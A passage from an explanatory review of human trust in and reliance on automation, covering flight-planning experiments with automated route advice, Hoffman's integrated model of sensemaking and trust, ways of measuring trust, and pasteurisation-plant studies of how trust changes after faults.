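Several of them found the western route but rejected it because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no third option in mind, so they went back to the eastern route, which the computer had suggested. They had held the western route to a strict criterion but accepted the eastern one by default. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this "elimination by aspects", in which a person drops an option that fails on one criterion without asking how it compares overall.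 One pilot in the constraints group found the same turbulence on his western route, raised the planned altitude on that leg to avoid it, and kept the route.

The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He picked each navigation point because it looked better than its neighbours, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. Another sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. While planning the first part of the flight, some pilots looked at the forecast instead of the current weather they needed, apparently without realising which display they had open.

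In *Enroute Flight Planning*, Smith and McCoy (1991) report that all four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route judged it very poor in the debriefing, when the researchers took them through the full range of solutions. The pilots evidently knew enough about summer storms in Texas to recognise the better route, but the order in which they saw the options and the criterion they applied seem to have kept them from using that knowledge in time.

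It is less certain how much of this was due to the automatic suggestion. Smith and colleagues emphasise that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, a difference between four pilots and one. According to an exact test, counts at least as uneven as 1, 3 and 4 would occur about 45% of the time even if the three versions had made no difference. The evidence for a benefit in Case 2 is slightly stronger. Layton and colleagues report it as significant (p < 0.044), though an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.09. The differences in Case 1 are much too large to attribute to chance.

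The count for the constraints group is also a little uncertain. The 1991 progress report, written when the researchers had tested 27 of the pilots, gives it as none out of nine, while the final paper gives three out of ten. One more pilot cannot account for that difference, so the team must have classified some choices differently.

The design also mixes several influences. The automatic group received advice earlier than the constraints group, and that advice was based on limits that no pilot had chosen. Because the order of the cases was fixed, pilots in the automatic group had also seen two sensible suggestions before the poor one appeared. The computer's performance up to that point justified some trust. A pilot could have known to trust it less in Case 3 only by knowing about its process, specifically that it ignored the uncertainty in forecasts.

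### What the software left out

Case 4 had no right answer. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. Going north was three minutes faster and used about 2% less fuel, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. Some wanted to save fuel, while others thought the extra distance from the storm was worth the added time and fuel. The version of the tool made no clear difference in their choices.

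Differences like these are a problem for any software that judges plans by fixed criteria. The search function could account for turbulence, precipitation, destination and distance, but pilots also cared about things it did not represent. One told Smith and McCoy that going west of the storms left "a lot more options". In Case 3, a sketcher decided to start on a far western route while he looked for a better one, noting that he could land at Albuquerque, El Paso or Dallas if necessary. Another pilot chose a western route knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed. A route that keeps several airports within reach is valuable because the plan may have to change, and a comparison of fuel and arrival times does not show this.

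This is the closest the experiment comes to flexecution. The pilots only had to choose a route, and the case ended before they could fly it, so they could not discover a new goal on the way. The study provides strong evidence that advice affects how people choose between means, but little evidence about how it affects the way they revise goals.

### Brittleness and the person in the loop

The computer's failure in Case 3 is an example of brittleness, the abrupt failure of a system in situations its designers did not anticipate. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) uses the word a little more broadly and traces brittleness to four causes: designers may fail to think of a situation, they may knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money, they may misjudge how the system will behave, or programmers may implement a sound design incorrectly.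 The flight-planning tool, which used a simplified model, worked well when the storms were compact but failed when a forecast error of a few miles could close the route.

Organisations usually guard against brittleness by leaving the final decision to a person, who is supposed to notice when the advice is bad. This works only if the person judges the situation independently, and advice can affect that judgement. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, and Smith's 1997 analysis combines the two groups. Across all 57 participants, a suggestion that appeared early in a person's evaluation could affect how they assessed the situation and how they compared the alternatives. When the suggestion was poor, it could push them strongly towards a poor decision.

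Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to pilots, who normally see less of the planning. But both groups used the same tool in the same four cases, so the combined analysis covers only one piece of software and one deliberately chosen failure. It cannot show how often early advice does harm in ordinary work, where most suggestions may be good.

Making people do more planning themselves is not a reliable solution either. Layton and colleagues reject the rule "avoid excessive automation in order to keep the person involved" as too simple, because one sketcher in Case 3 was fully involved and still came up with the poor eastern route on his own. They also find "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. Designers need to know why people act as they do in particular situations, and the label does not explain why the sketchers zoomed in at one navigation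 point or why a pilot who had found the better route gave it up.

Even specialists find this difficult. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. They did not foresee the effect on Case 1 because they had not worked through the case leg by leg as the sketchers would. They conclude that designers should write out what users are likely to see and do in each of many scenarios, then test the design on real users to catch what they missed.

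### When people reject good advice

People also turn down good plans. Smith and colleagues suspected that software that plans differently from people might produce plans and explanations that people find hard to accept. In his research on air traffic controllers, Carl Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between how a person would solve a problem and how the automation solves it.

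An experimenter could test whether this match matters by presenting people's own solutions to them as automated advice. Air traffic controllers could resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator, then later face the same conflicts, altered so that the controllers do not recognise them. The second time, they would receive advice that they believe is automated but is actually either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different but workable one. If controllers accepted their own solutions more often, that would suggest they prefer their own way of doing things, since both kinds of advice would have worked.

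A designer who expected such a preference could make automation imitate its users, which might raise acceptance, at least at first. But advice that matches a person's own thinking does little to catch errors in it. The sketchers who went south in Case 2 might have been happy with a computer that also recommended that route because the storm looked smaller, but they would have learned nothing about the headwinds.

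Flyways, an AI system that suggests routes to airline dispatchers, often presents options they might not have considered, according to Aerospace America. When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, the system prompts the dispatcher for a reason, such as the weather, and learns from the answer. This can supply knowledge the software lacked, but it could also train the software to stop offering unfamiliar routes, including good ones. The reason helps to tell these cases apart, because "there is a storm there" is information about the route, while "we never go that way" may only be a habit.

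### Advice before or after the person's own plan

One way to preserve independent judgement is to have the person plan first and the computer comment afterwards, which researchers call critiquing. The flight-planning experiment did not include it, but the four cases give some idea of how it would work. In Case 2, the sketchers who chose a southern route would probably have switched to a northern one after a comment about headwinds, and they would have received that comment after studying the weather for themselves.

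Case 3 is less encouraging, because a critique based on the same model would have been as brittle as the suggestion. It would have flagged the turbulence on the western route but not the gap between the storms to the east. The pilot would at least have had his own plan and reasons to compare with the critique, and in the sketching group nine out of ten pilots had planned something other than the eastern route.

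Critiquing also takes time. Two of the sketchers in Case 3 made six attempts at a route before they settled on one, which would be hard for a crew already flying towards the weather. A person who has committed to a plan may also defend it against a sound objection, using the same kind of knowledge shields that protect a mistaken frame. To measure the effect of timing alone, an experiment would have to give people identical advice, some good and some bad, either before or after they had made their own plan. Comparing the three versions of the flight-planning tool cannot isolate that effect, because they differed in more than timing.

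Layton and colleagues proposed two other solutions. The first is a display that makes routes easier to draw and judge, for example by dimming every segment on the map that passes through more than light turbulence. In the second, the computer would work out the best route of each kind, such as north and south of a storm, and show them together for the pilot to compare. They speculated that both would keep pilots involved, because pilots would have to look at the data to choose between the alternatives. They also suggested warning pilots about any route that passes too close to a developing storm, or preventing the computer from proposing such routes. They cautioned that people might fixate on the options shown and overlook a better one that the computer had missed.

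Commercial software now offers part of this. Skywise (2026) describes a tool for dispatchers that fully calculates several routes at once and lists them in a table, with colours to show whether each is valid. Dispatchers can sort the table by attributes such as fuel burn or total distance. The table makes routes much easier to compare than they were for a pilot sketching them one at a time. But sorting by a single column could encourage dispatchers to judge a route on one criterion, the habit that misled pilots in Case 3. A dispatcher who sorts by fuel sees the route with the lowest fuel burn first, but that route may save fuel by passing through a gap that will have closed by the time the aircraft arrives.

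## Hoffman's model of cognitive work, trust and reliance

A dispatcher who doubts the cheapest route in the table can choose another or use the software differently, perhaps by running the calculation again with a newer forecast. To decide, he has to think about both the weather and the software. Hoffman's short 2013 conference paper, *An Integrated Model of Macrocognitive Work and Trust in Automation*, presents one model that tries to cover this kind of thinking, along with trust in the software and reliance on it.

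### Four connected loops

Hoffman took two existing models, the data/frame model of sensemaking and the flexecution model of replanning, and applied each of them twice, once to the world and once to the technology. The result is four loops. For the dispatcher, they look like this:

- Making sense of the world: how is the storm developing?
- Making sense of the technology: what does the software know about the storm, and how old is its forecast?
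- Replanning the work: should the flight take another route, or go to another airport?
- Replanning the use of the technology: should he change the settings, try another tool or work out the fuel himself?

The loops depend on each other because people at work seldom see or control the world directly. The dispatcher learns about the storm from a screen, so he understands the storm only as well as he understands what the screen shows. He also plans the flight using software, so he can change the plan quickly only if he knows how to work the software.

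The model's central claim is that trust arises between the two kinds of sensemaking, and reliance between the two kinds of replanning. Suppose the predicted fuel use looks too low. Either there is a strong tailwind or the software has the wind wrong, and as the dispatcher works out which, his trust in the software rises or falls. Reliance depends on what he can do next. With ten minutes until departure, he may rely on the software despite his low trust in it, because checking the figure would take half an hour.

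Lee and See separated trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour. Hoffman adds a proposal about where in the work each comes from. In his model, trust emerges from several processes that run in parallel and affect one another. These processes form loops with no fixed start or finish. Even a surprise doesn't start them, because a person must already have had some frame in mind to be surprised. Hoffman also objects to the usual models of trust, which treat it as a state and try to predict its level.

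The two halves of the model match closely, partly because Hoffman revised Klein's flexecution model to give it the same structure as the data/frame model before joining them, as Hutton explains. This makes the combined model easier to use, since an analyst can look for corresponding activities in all four loops. However, the match is a design choice, so it is not evidence that people understand situations and act on them in corresponding ways.

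### Coding what a person says

Researchers who study reasoning at work often ask people to think aloud, then divide the transcript, called a protocol, into short statements. They categorize each statement, using labels such as "observe", "decide" or "act", and arrange the categories into a hierarchy of tasks and goals. According to Hoffman, none of these methods had a single vocabulary for cognitive work, trust and reliance. With the integrated model, a researcher can record, for example, that someone is questioning their explanation of the weather while changing how they use the radar.

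In the following invented transcript, a river forecaster is on duty during a night of heavy rain. Her software uses rainfall data and the water level at an upstream gauge to predict how high the river will rise and when it will peak.

| | What she says | Active loop | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It's been pouring in the hills since ten, so the river must be coming up." | World: elaborating a frame | Not in question | The software runs on its usual settings |
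| 2 | "But the upstream gauge has said 1.42 metres for two hours." | World: questioning the frame | Uncertain, since the gauge could be wrong | No change |
| 3 | "Not a centimetre up or down. That's a stuck sensor. Silt, probably." | Technology: finding a new frame | Falls sharply for this gauge | No change |
| 4 | "And the software starts from that number, so its peak is too low." | Technology: elaborating the frame | Falls for tonight's prediction | No change |
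| 5 | "I'll take that gauge out and start from the one at the bridge." | Use of the technology: replanning | No change | Moves from the upstream gauge to the bridge gauge |
| 6 | "Right, 3.6 metres by five. Before, it was 2.9 by seven." | World: elaborating the original frame | Seems to recover for the new prediction | No change |
| 7 | "So the warning can't wait until morning. It goes out now." | Work: replanning | No change | Increases, because a public warning now depends on the prediction |
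| 8 | "And I want somebody to read the painted scale on the bridge, in case that gauge goes too." | Use of the technology: replanning | Depends on the result of the check | Continues, with a person checking |

The forecaster stops trusting the upstream gauge in line 3 but keeps using it until line 5. A record of her mouse clicks would show only the switch, not the reasoning behind it. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar pattern as a threshold effect, in which people tend to keep their reliance fixed while their trust changes. Reliance therefore tends to be all or nothing, even when trust changes gradually.

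Some lines are hard to code. Sensible coders might disagree about whether line 2 is about the river or the gauge. Line 6 is harder, because the forecaster does not say she trusts the new prediction. A coder would probably infer it from line 7, where she acts on it. But that uses reliance as evidence of trust, which blurs the distinction the model is supposed to preserve. An analyst could avoid this by asking her to rate her trust in each gauge every few minutes, although the interruptions might change how she works. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which Hoffman wrote with three colleagues, similarly recommends measuring trust repeatedly during a task. None of the trust questionnaires they reviewed treated trust as a process.

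### The weather forecasters

Hoffman tried the method on existing protocols from expert weather forecasters. Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues (2006), in *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters*, had collected them because weather services lose expertise when experienced staff retire or move to other posts. Since the protocols were not designed to test the model, nobody had prompted the forecasters to talk about trust in a way that would suit it, which is an advantage. But nobody had asked the follow-up questions that would have made their trust clear, either.

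In the reanalysis, forecasters tended to question a frame before they preserved it, as the model predicts. In some cases, justified mistrust of the technology was connected with major changes to their plans. They also often had to make sense of their equipment, especially the weather radar.

The paper does not say how many forecasters or statements the reanalysis covered, how often each pattern appeared, or whether a second person coded the protocols. This makes the first finding hard to interpret. If a third of all statements questioned a frame, about a third of the statements that preserved one would come straight after a questioning statement by chance alone. The finding is also not very surprising, since people usually have to notice a contradiction before they can explain it away. It would be more informative to know how often questioning a frame led to preserving it and how often it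 led to replacing it.

The finding about justified mistrust depends on the coder knowing whether the technology was wrong. In the invented transcript, a technician could check the gauge for silt the next day. A radar image from years ago is harder to check, and the paper does not explain how Hoffman decided which mistrust was justified.

Hoffman saw no sign that stopping to think about the radar made forecasters worse at forecasting, though it might be expected to distract them and add to their mental workload. Their knowledge of what their instruments could and could not do seemed to fit smoothly into their reasoning about the weather. He calls this a hypothesis that "deserves further study".

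The hypothesis is plausible for experts whose work is mostly interpreting instruments. For a forecaster, asking whether a radar echo is real is part of forecasting. It is less plausible for a pilot, who has to keep flying the aircraft while working out why a display has failed. Novices may also find it harder to judge whether an echo is real, since they have to work out things about the radar that an expert already knows. A researcher could test the hypothesis by introducing faults into a simulated radar and comparing the forecasts and workload of experts and novices with and without the faults. Protocols alone cannot settle the question, because they don't show what people failed to notice while they were talking.

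### Kinds of trust

The forecaster's attitude to her gauges is more complicated than the rise and fall of "trust" coded in the transcript. Hoffman and colleagues describe trust as a family of relations and list seven of them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What the person believes about the automation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, or faith | What it does is correct | A trainee copies the predicted peak into a warning without looking at the gauges |
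| Skeptical trust | Some of what it does may be correct | A forecaster checks every predicted peak against a second source |
| Circumscribed trust | It is correct for now, or for certain functions | She trusts the software on how high the river will rise but not on when |
| Contingent trust | It is correct in some circumstances | She trusts it in rain but not when snow is melting |
| Swift trust | She has to treat it as correct because the situation is urgent | A replacement takes over in the middle of a flood and uses software she has never seen |
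| Antitrust | Some of what it does may be correct, but it will certainly fail at some point | A forecaster keeps a printed table of past floods in her desk |
| Swift antitrust | Anything it does may be wrong | She learns at two in the morning that somebody has tampered with the gauges |

The idea of swift trust comes from research on temporary groups, whose members have to work together before they know each other. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) applies it to teams of people and robots. People can develop swift trust in a stranger just because of the stranger's profession or position, and in a machine just because of the pressure of the situation.

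The category of swift trust covers two different things, though. The replacement forecaster may rely on the unfamiliar software only because she has no time to do anything else, so we can infer little about her attitude from her reliance. Hoffman and colleagues also count the novice's belief that computers are infallible as swift trust, and this trust by default is certainly an attitude. They expect contingent trust to develop later, as people use the automation in different circumstances. Novices who trust by default need to learn when the machine fails, whereas the replacement forecaster may already know that it can fail and need a quick way to check it.

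Hoffman and colleagues define antitrust inconsistently. They introduce it as a skeptical assessment of a work system, then describe it as confidence, "to the point of certainty", that the technology will fail, frustrate people and force them to find workarounds. Elsewhere they equate it with unjustified mistrust. But all technology fails at some point, so someone who is certain it will fail is right. It is clearer to treat antitrust as an expectation of failure and ask separately whether the person expects failure too often.

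### The forecasters who never trust their technology

The main example of antitrust is the weather forecasters who answered "Never!" when researchers asked whether they trusted their technology. Their answers come from the same 2006 project as the protocols that Hoffman reanalysed. They still rely on the technology every day, since without radar, satellites and computer models they could say very little about tomorrow's weather.

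The answer and the behaviour are easier to reconcile if "never" means "never completely". A forecaster can be certain that the radar will mislead her some night this winter and still think that tonight's image is probably right. She may also find a doubtful image worth looking at because she has no better source. Either way, her mistrust affects how she relies on the radar more than whether she does. She compares it with the satellite image and telephones an observer when the two disagree. In the integrated model, she is making sense of the technology and replanning its use.

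Antitrust can therefore be useful, and is probably one reason experienced forecasters catch errors that a trainee would miss. But checks and workarounds take time, and a forecaster who expects every instrument to fail may check a good one as often as a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that jaded experts could benefit from information that moves them from unjustified mistrust towards justified trust.

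A short answer to a general question is also weak evidence of a person's attitude. "Never!" might be a professional joke, or a warning to a visitor who seems too impressed by the equipment. The question covers all the technology in the office, and a forecaster might give different answers about the radar's ability to locate rain, its ability to measure rain, and a computer that crashed the week before.

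### Justified and unjustified attitudes at the same time

Trust or mistrust is justified if the machine's actual behaviour warrants it, and unjustified if it does not. Combining the two distinctions gives four possibilities, and the river forecaster can be in all four during one shift:

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | She trusts the bridge gauge, which is accurate tonight | She trusts the software's predicted peak time, although it does not know that a dam upstream has started releasing water |
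| Mistrust | She mistrusts the upstream gauge, which has silt in it | She mistrusts the satellite's rainfall estimate because it used to be poor, although an update fixed the problem last year |

Asking how much she trusts "the system" would combine these four attitudes into one number. That number could stay the same all night even if her trust in the upstream gauge fell sharply and her trust in the bridge gauge rose by the same amount. *Metrics for Explainable AI* describes such mixtures as normal. People always have some combination of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in computers, because they use them for different tasks and in different situations.

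*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses a similar table, with "warranted" and "unwarranted" in place of "justified" and "unjustified", but adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a trainee trusts the bridge gauge because its display looks modern. The gauge is accurate, so his trust matches its performance, but its accuracy is not the reason for his trust. If the gauge fails, he will probably go on trusting it because the display will look the same. An experiment that compares trust with accuracy at a single moment can't distinguish this trainee from somebody who has checked the gauge against the painted scale, but an experiment that changes the gauge's accuracy and measures trust again could.

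People also move between the four cells. *Metrics for Explainable AI* describes a possible path for somebody using an image classifier. A cautious user receives a good explanation of how the classifier works and develops justified trust in it. Then it makes a mistake no human would make, and the user starts to doubt all its classifications. This mistrust is unjustified, because one strange error does not make the other classifications unreliable. After further explanations and more experience of what the classifier gets right, the user settles on trust that suits the task. The paper offers this path as an illustration and does not report observing anyone who followed it.

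### Trusting as a continuing process

Because of changes like these, Hoffman prefers the verb "trusting" to the noun "trust". The 2009 paper compares trust to common ground, which people have to maintain. Trust can be stable for a while, but it depends on circumstances that may change. Hoffman returned to this argument in *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) and contrasted it with lists of factors that influence trust and with proposals for "designing in" trust. A designer can make a gauge display its recent readings, but a forecaster's trust in it will depend on how she interprets those readings at the time.

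Treating trust as a process need not conflict with defining it as an attitude. An attitude can change from minute to minute, and the forecaster's trust in her gauge at three o'clock is one moment in a longer process. The two views differ more over what to study. A researcher studying the attitude might measure it after the shift, when the forecaster already knows which gauge was stuck, while one studying the process would want to know when she began to doubt the gauge, why, and how long she took to act on that doubt.

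*Trusting Automation* holds that designers should aim to support the process of trusting, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They can do this by making automation responsive, so that people can influence it as well as be influenced by it. The forecaster's software is responsive in a simple sense, since it lets her remove a faulty gauge and run the prediction again. Without that option, she could have understood the fault perfectly and still had no good prediction.

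Calibration is still necessary, however. A forecaster could have a long and responsive exchange with her software and still end up trusting the wrong gauge. Somebody would have to compare her trust with what the gauges could do to decide whether the process had worked.

The process can also extend beyond one person. Hoffman and colleagues argue that low trust between parts of an organisation can be useful, because it can show a need for more resources or a different arrangement. For example, if several forecasters routinely leave out the same gauge, that is a good reason to send a technician, but nobody will know to send one if each forecaster works around the problem without telling anyone.

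### What the model adds, and how it could be wrong

Many researchers describe trust in automation by listing what influences it. Hoff and Bashir (2015), for example, systematically reviewed experiments from January 2002 to June 2013 and organised the results into a three-layer model. The factors in such a model come from experiments, so other researchers can vary them again and see whether trust changes as expected.

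A list of factors is less useful for explaining a particular night. The upstream gauge had been unreliable for two hours before the forecaster's trust in it changed. Her trust changed because she noticed that the reading was too steady, thought of silt, and realised that the software used the same number. The integrated model describes these steps and connects them to what she did about the flood. It also shows why the same fault might not affect another forecaster's trust, if he never looked at the gauge or thought the river was really that steady.

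The model's predictions are much less clear. On its simplest reading, teaching forecasters how gauges fail should mainly change their trust, because it helps them make sense of the technology. Giving them a button that removes a gauge from the calculation should mainly change their reliance, because it adds a way to use the technology. An experimenter could test this by giving some forecasters the lesson, some the button, some both and some neither, then measuring trust and reliance separately.

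Hoffman's model allows all four loops to run at once, affect one another and begin anywhere, so it is compatible with almost any result. If the button changed trust as much as the lesson did, that would seem to count against the model, but a supporter could reply that the loops interact and that forecasters learned about the gauge by removing it and seeing how the prediction changed. If the lesson changed reliance, the supporter could say that people act on what they have understood. To make the model testable, Hoffman or somebody else would have to specify beforehand which connections should be strong, which should be weak, and how quickly one loop should affect another.

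Hoffman argues that the complexity of such systems cannot be reduced or simplified. That may be true of the work, but a model can only predict what should not happen if it leaves something out. Hoffman's model is "strong" by Hutton's distinction because it has continuous loops, but so far researchers have mainly used it as they use weak models, to describe reasoning after the fact. It can still be a good coding scheme if coders can apply it consistently and it helps them notice things they would otherwise miss. Researchers could check both without first proving the theory right.

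Hutton values the attempt to unify macrocognitive models but says the evidence for validating them is limited. The integrated model also depends on two parent models that researchers have tested very little, so any weakness in those carries over. In 2017, Hoffman published a taxonomy of "emergent trusting" as a chapter in a book on cognitive systems engineering. A taxonomy can help researchers name what they see more precisely, but it does not test whether trust arises between the two sensemaking loops.

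Field research on AI has produced relevant evidence but has not tested the model directly. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked about incidents in which trust in an AI system used for intelligence work had risen or fallen. The most common factors were the system's performance and how well it could be explained, and most incidents involved at least two factors. This fits Hoffman's view that trust has several interacting sources, but it also fits the simpler view that trust depends on many separate factors.

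Their other main finding, that trust often depended on other people, is more of a problem for the model. These people included those who developed the AI or used its output, and it also mattered whether the eventual users had taken part in the development. The four loops describe a worker, the world and the technology, but have no separate place for other people, such as a colleague who tells a forecaster that a gauge has been sticking all week. A coder could classify the remark as data about the technology, but the forecaster also has to decide whether to believe the colleague.

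*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) asks whether current cognitive models can support experts in adopting AI, and argues for studying this in defence workplaces where people use it. Those workplaces would also be good places to test the coding scheme on new cases, with counts and a second coder. Hoffman also proposed the model as a starting point for computer simulations. A programmer writing one would have to decide how much mistrust makes a simulated forecaster stop using a gauge, and researchers could then compare that threshold with real forecasters' behaviour.

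## How trust is measured and how it changes with experience

Nobody can observe a forecaster's trust directly. To compare her trust with a simulated forecaster's, a researcher can give her a questionnaire, ask her for a quick rating every few minutes, or record when she relies on a gauge and when she works around it. These methods often give different results, and none measures trust completely.

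### Questionnaires and repeated ratings

The simplest questionnaire is a single question, such as how much a person trusts the system. This is still common, according to *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023). Two-question versions measure either trust in the machine and confidence in oneself, or trust and distrust separately, in case a person has a lot of both. Longer questionnaires divide trust into several factors, such as how competent or predictable the machine seems. Many researchers have written their own, which makes their results hard to compare.

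In their meta-analysis, Razin and Feigh identified the most cited and best-validated questionnaires on trust in automation and robots, and worked out which factors were the same thing under different names. To see how the factors influence one another, they then combined the regression models from experiments that had used questionnaires with several factors. They conclude that the results are converging on one structure, which they take to be the psychological model behind people's answers.

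One of Razin and Feigh's criteria for a good questionnaire is internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to questions about the same factor agree. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. They want an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental questionnaire and 0.8 for an established one, but less than 0.95, because a very high value suggests that several questions are the same question reworded. Alpha also rises as a questionnaire gets longer. Consistent answers don't guarantee that the questions are about trust, since ten questions about how modern the software looks could also produce them.

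The convergence should help researchers choose questions, but it is only a convergence among questionnaires. Someone who rates a machine as competent will probably also rate it as dependable, whether or not she would rely on it in an emergency. Razin and Feigh deliberately limit their model to trust that people are conscious of and can report. They also define trust broadly enough to include an attitude, a belief, a willingness or even reliance, so it is not entirely clear what the questionnaires are converging on.

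Researchers usually give long questionnaires after the work is over. Repeated ratings during the work can show when trust falls, but the interruptions may lead a forecaster to examine a gauge more closely than she otherwise would. Physiological measures, such as brain activity, skin conductance and gaze, avoid the interruptions, but Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) caution in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that the meaning of these measures depends heavily on the task. For example, a pilot's skin response may come from doubts about the autopilot or from turbulence.

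### What an acceptance rate hides

Reliance is easier to observe than trust, and it is what affects the work. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that reliance usually rises with trust, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely. For a machine that gives advice, the most common measure of reliance is the acceptance rate, the share of the machine's answers that a person accepts.

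Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that Ana and Ben each accept 80 of its answers.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

Only Ben can tell good advice from bad. Ana accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, so her choices are no better than chance, even though she looks perfectly calibrated because her acceptance rate equals the machine's accuracy.

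If the cases are yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Ana then gets 68 cases right, 64 by accepting right answers and 4 by rejecting wrong ones. Ben gets 92. Ana would have done better by accepting every answer, which would have given her 80.

Even the full table doesn't measure trust. Ben may know the subject so well that he would reject the wrong answers whatever he thought of the machine. To learn about his trust, a researcher would also need his ratings, and would have to check whether they are lower for the kinds of cases where the machine does badly. Many studies are less careful, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers have used the number of accepted recommendations to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

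### The dispute over folk concepts

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that some popular concepts in the study of automation are folk models, or everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example was complacency. An investigator might say that a pilot did not monitor the autopilot because he was complacent, but the only evidence that he was complacent is that he did not monitor it.

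Dekker and Hollnagel argue that a folk model substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea down into parts that researchers can measure. No observation can prove such a model wrong, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for. They wanted models of what people can be observed doing, rather than of uncertain states of mind. The explanation "She relied on the machine because she trusted it" is open to the same criticism if her reliance is the only sign of her trust.

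In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended all three concepts by citing a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure the concepts through ratings, behaviour and physiology, and can distinguish them from performance itself. If they are right, experiments can show a claim about trust to be false. For instance, if operators' trust ratings before a fault had no relation to who switched the automation off afterwards, that would count against the idea that trust guides reliance.

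The reply is convincing for studies that measure trust separately from reliance, and preferably before it. It is much less convincing for an accident report that infers a crew's trust from their failure to take over. For a similar reason, Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow to guide design.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Some of the best evidence that trust is more than a label comes from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats milk or juice to kill bacteria. Liquid that is too cool has to be heated again, and liquid that gets too hot spoils. The operator can control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenter can make the equipment faulty.

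Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) ran two experiments with a milk plant. They varied how accurately a pump followed its setting and how accurately its display showed what it was doing, and had operators rate their trust. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error, which an operator can learn to correct for. The operators did not start to distrust similar controllers that worked independently. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't.

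Muir expected trust in a machine to develop as it does in a close relationship between people, based first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. The operators' ratings suggested the opposite order, with faith first. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work, so they initially had to base their trust on its purpose rather than its performance.

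The order has not held up well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, and later with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Her first group used automatic control more than manual, unlike Muir and Moray's operators, so people in the two studies based their trust on different experience of the machine. Studies this small can't settle which order is typical.

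Trust in another person seems to work in a similar way. In *The dynamics of trust* (2000), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues let operators of a simulated plant hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but was really the same controller. Trust predicted whether people handed over the pump in both cases, but more weakly when they thought the partner was human. In that case, they also considered how trustworthy they themselves seemed, and were more willing to delegate if they thought they didn't seem very trustworthy.

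### Trust from one trial to the next

John Lee and Moray used a simulated orange juice plant to study how trust changes over time. Each operator completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. In some trials, a fault made the plant depart from what the operator had set. The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which with the products worked out are:

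T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it.

- T is trust. The term 0.570 T(t−1) means that 57% of the last rating carries over, which gives trust its inertia.
- F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and 0 for no fault. Each step lowers trust by 0.740 points at once.
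- The term 0.296 F(t−1) has a plus sign because a fault in the last trial has already lowered T(t−1). Without this term, too much of that loss would carry over.
- P is performance, as a percentage of the best possible. Ten more percentage points raise trust by 0.62.
- The term 0.013 P(t−1) is a small correction of the same kind for the last trial's performance.
- The last term, a(t), is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

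Suppose a plant has long been running at 80% performance without faults. The equation then gives a trust rating of 9.1. If a 30% fault occurs in one trial and performance drops to 60%, trust falls to 5.7. If the next four trials are normal, the ratings will be 8.3, 8.6, 8.8 and 9.0. Most of the loss disappears in the first normal trial, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43% per trial.

If the fault continues, trust falls further over the next few trials before levelling off. It can rise again if the operator learns to work around the fault, because performance then improves. Lee and See also report this pattern in the experiments.

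The equation summarizes one experiment and is not a law. At 100% performance with no faults, it would eventually give a rating of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. It also predicts that trust always returns to its old level once faults stop and performance recovers, but Lee and See report that in Lee and Moray's study, trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. Jieun Lee, however, says in the abstract that error-free experience can make up for the loss.

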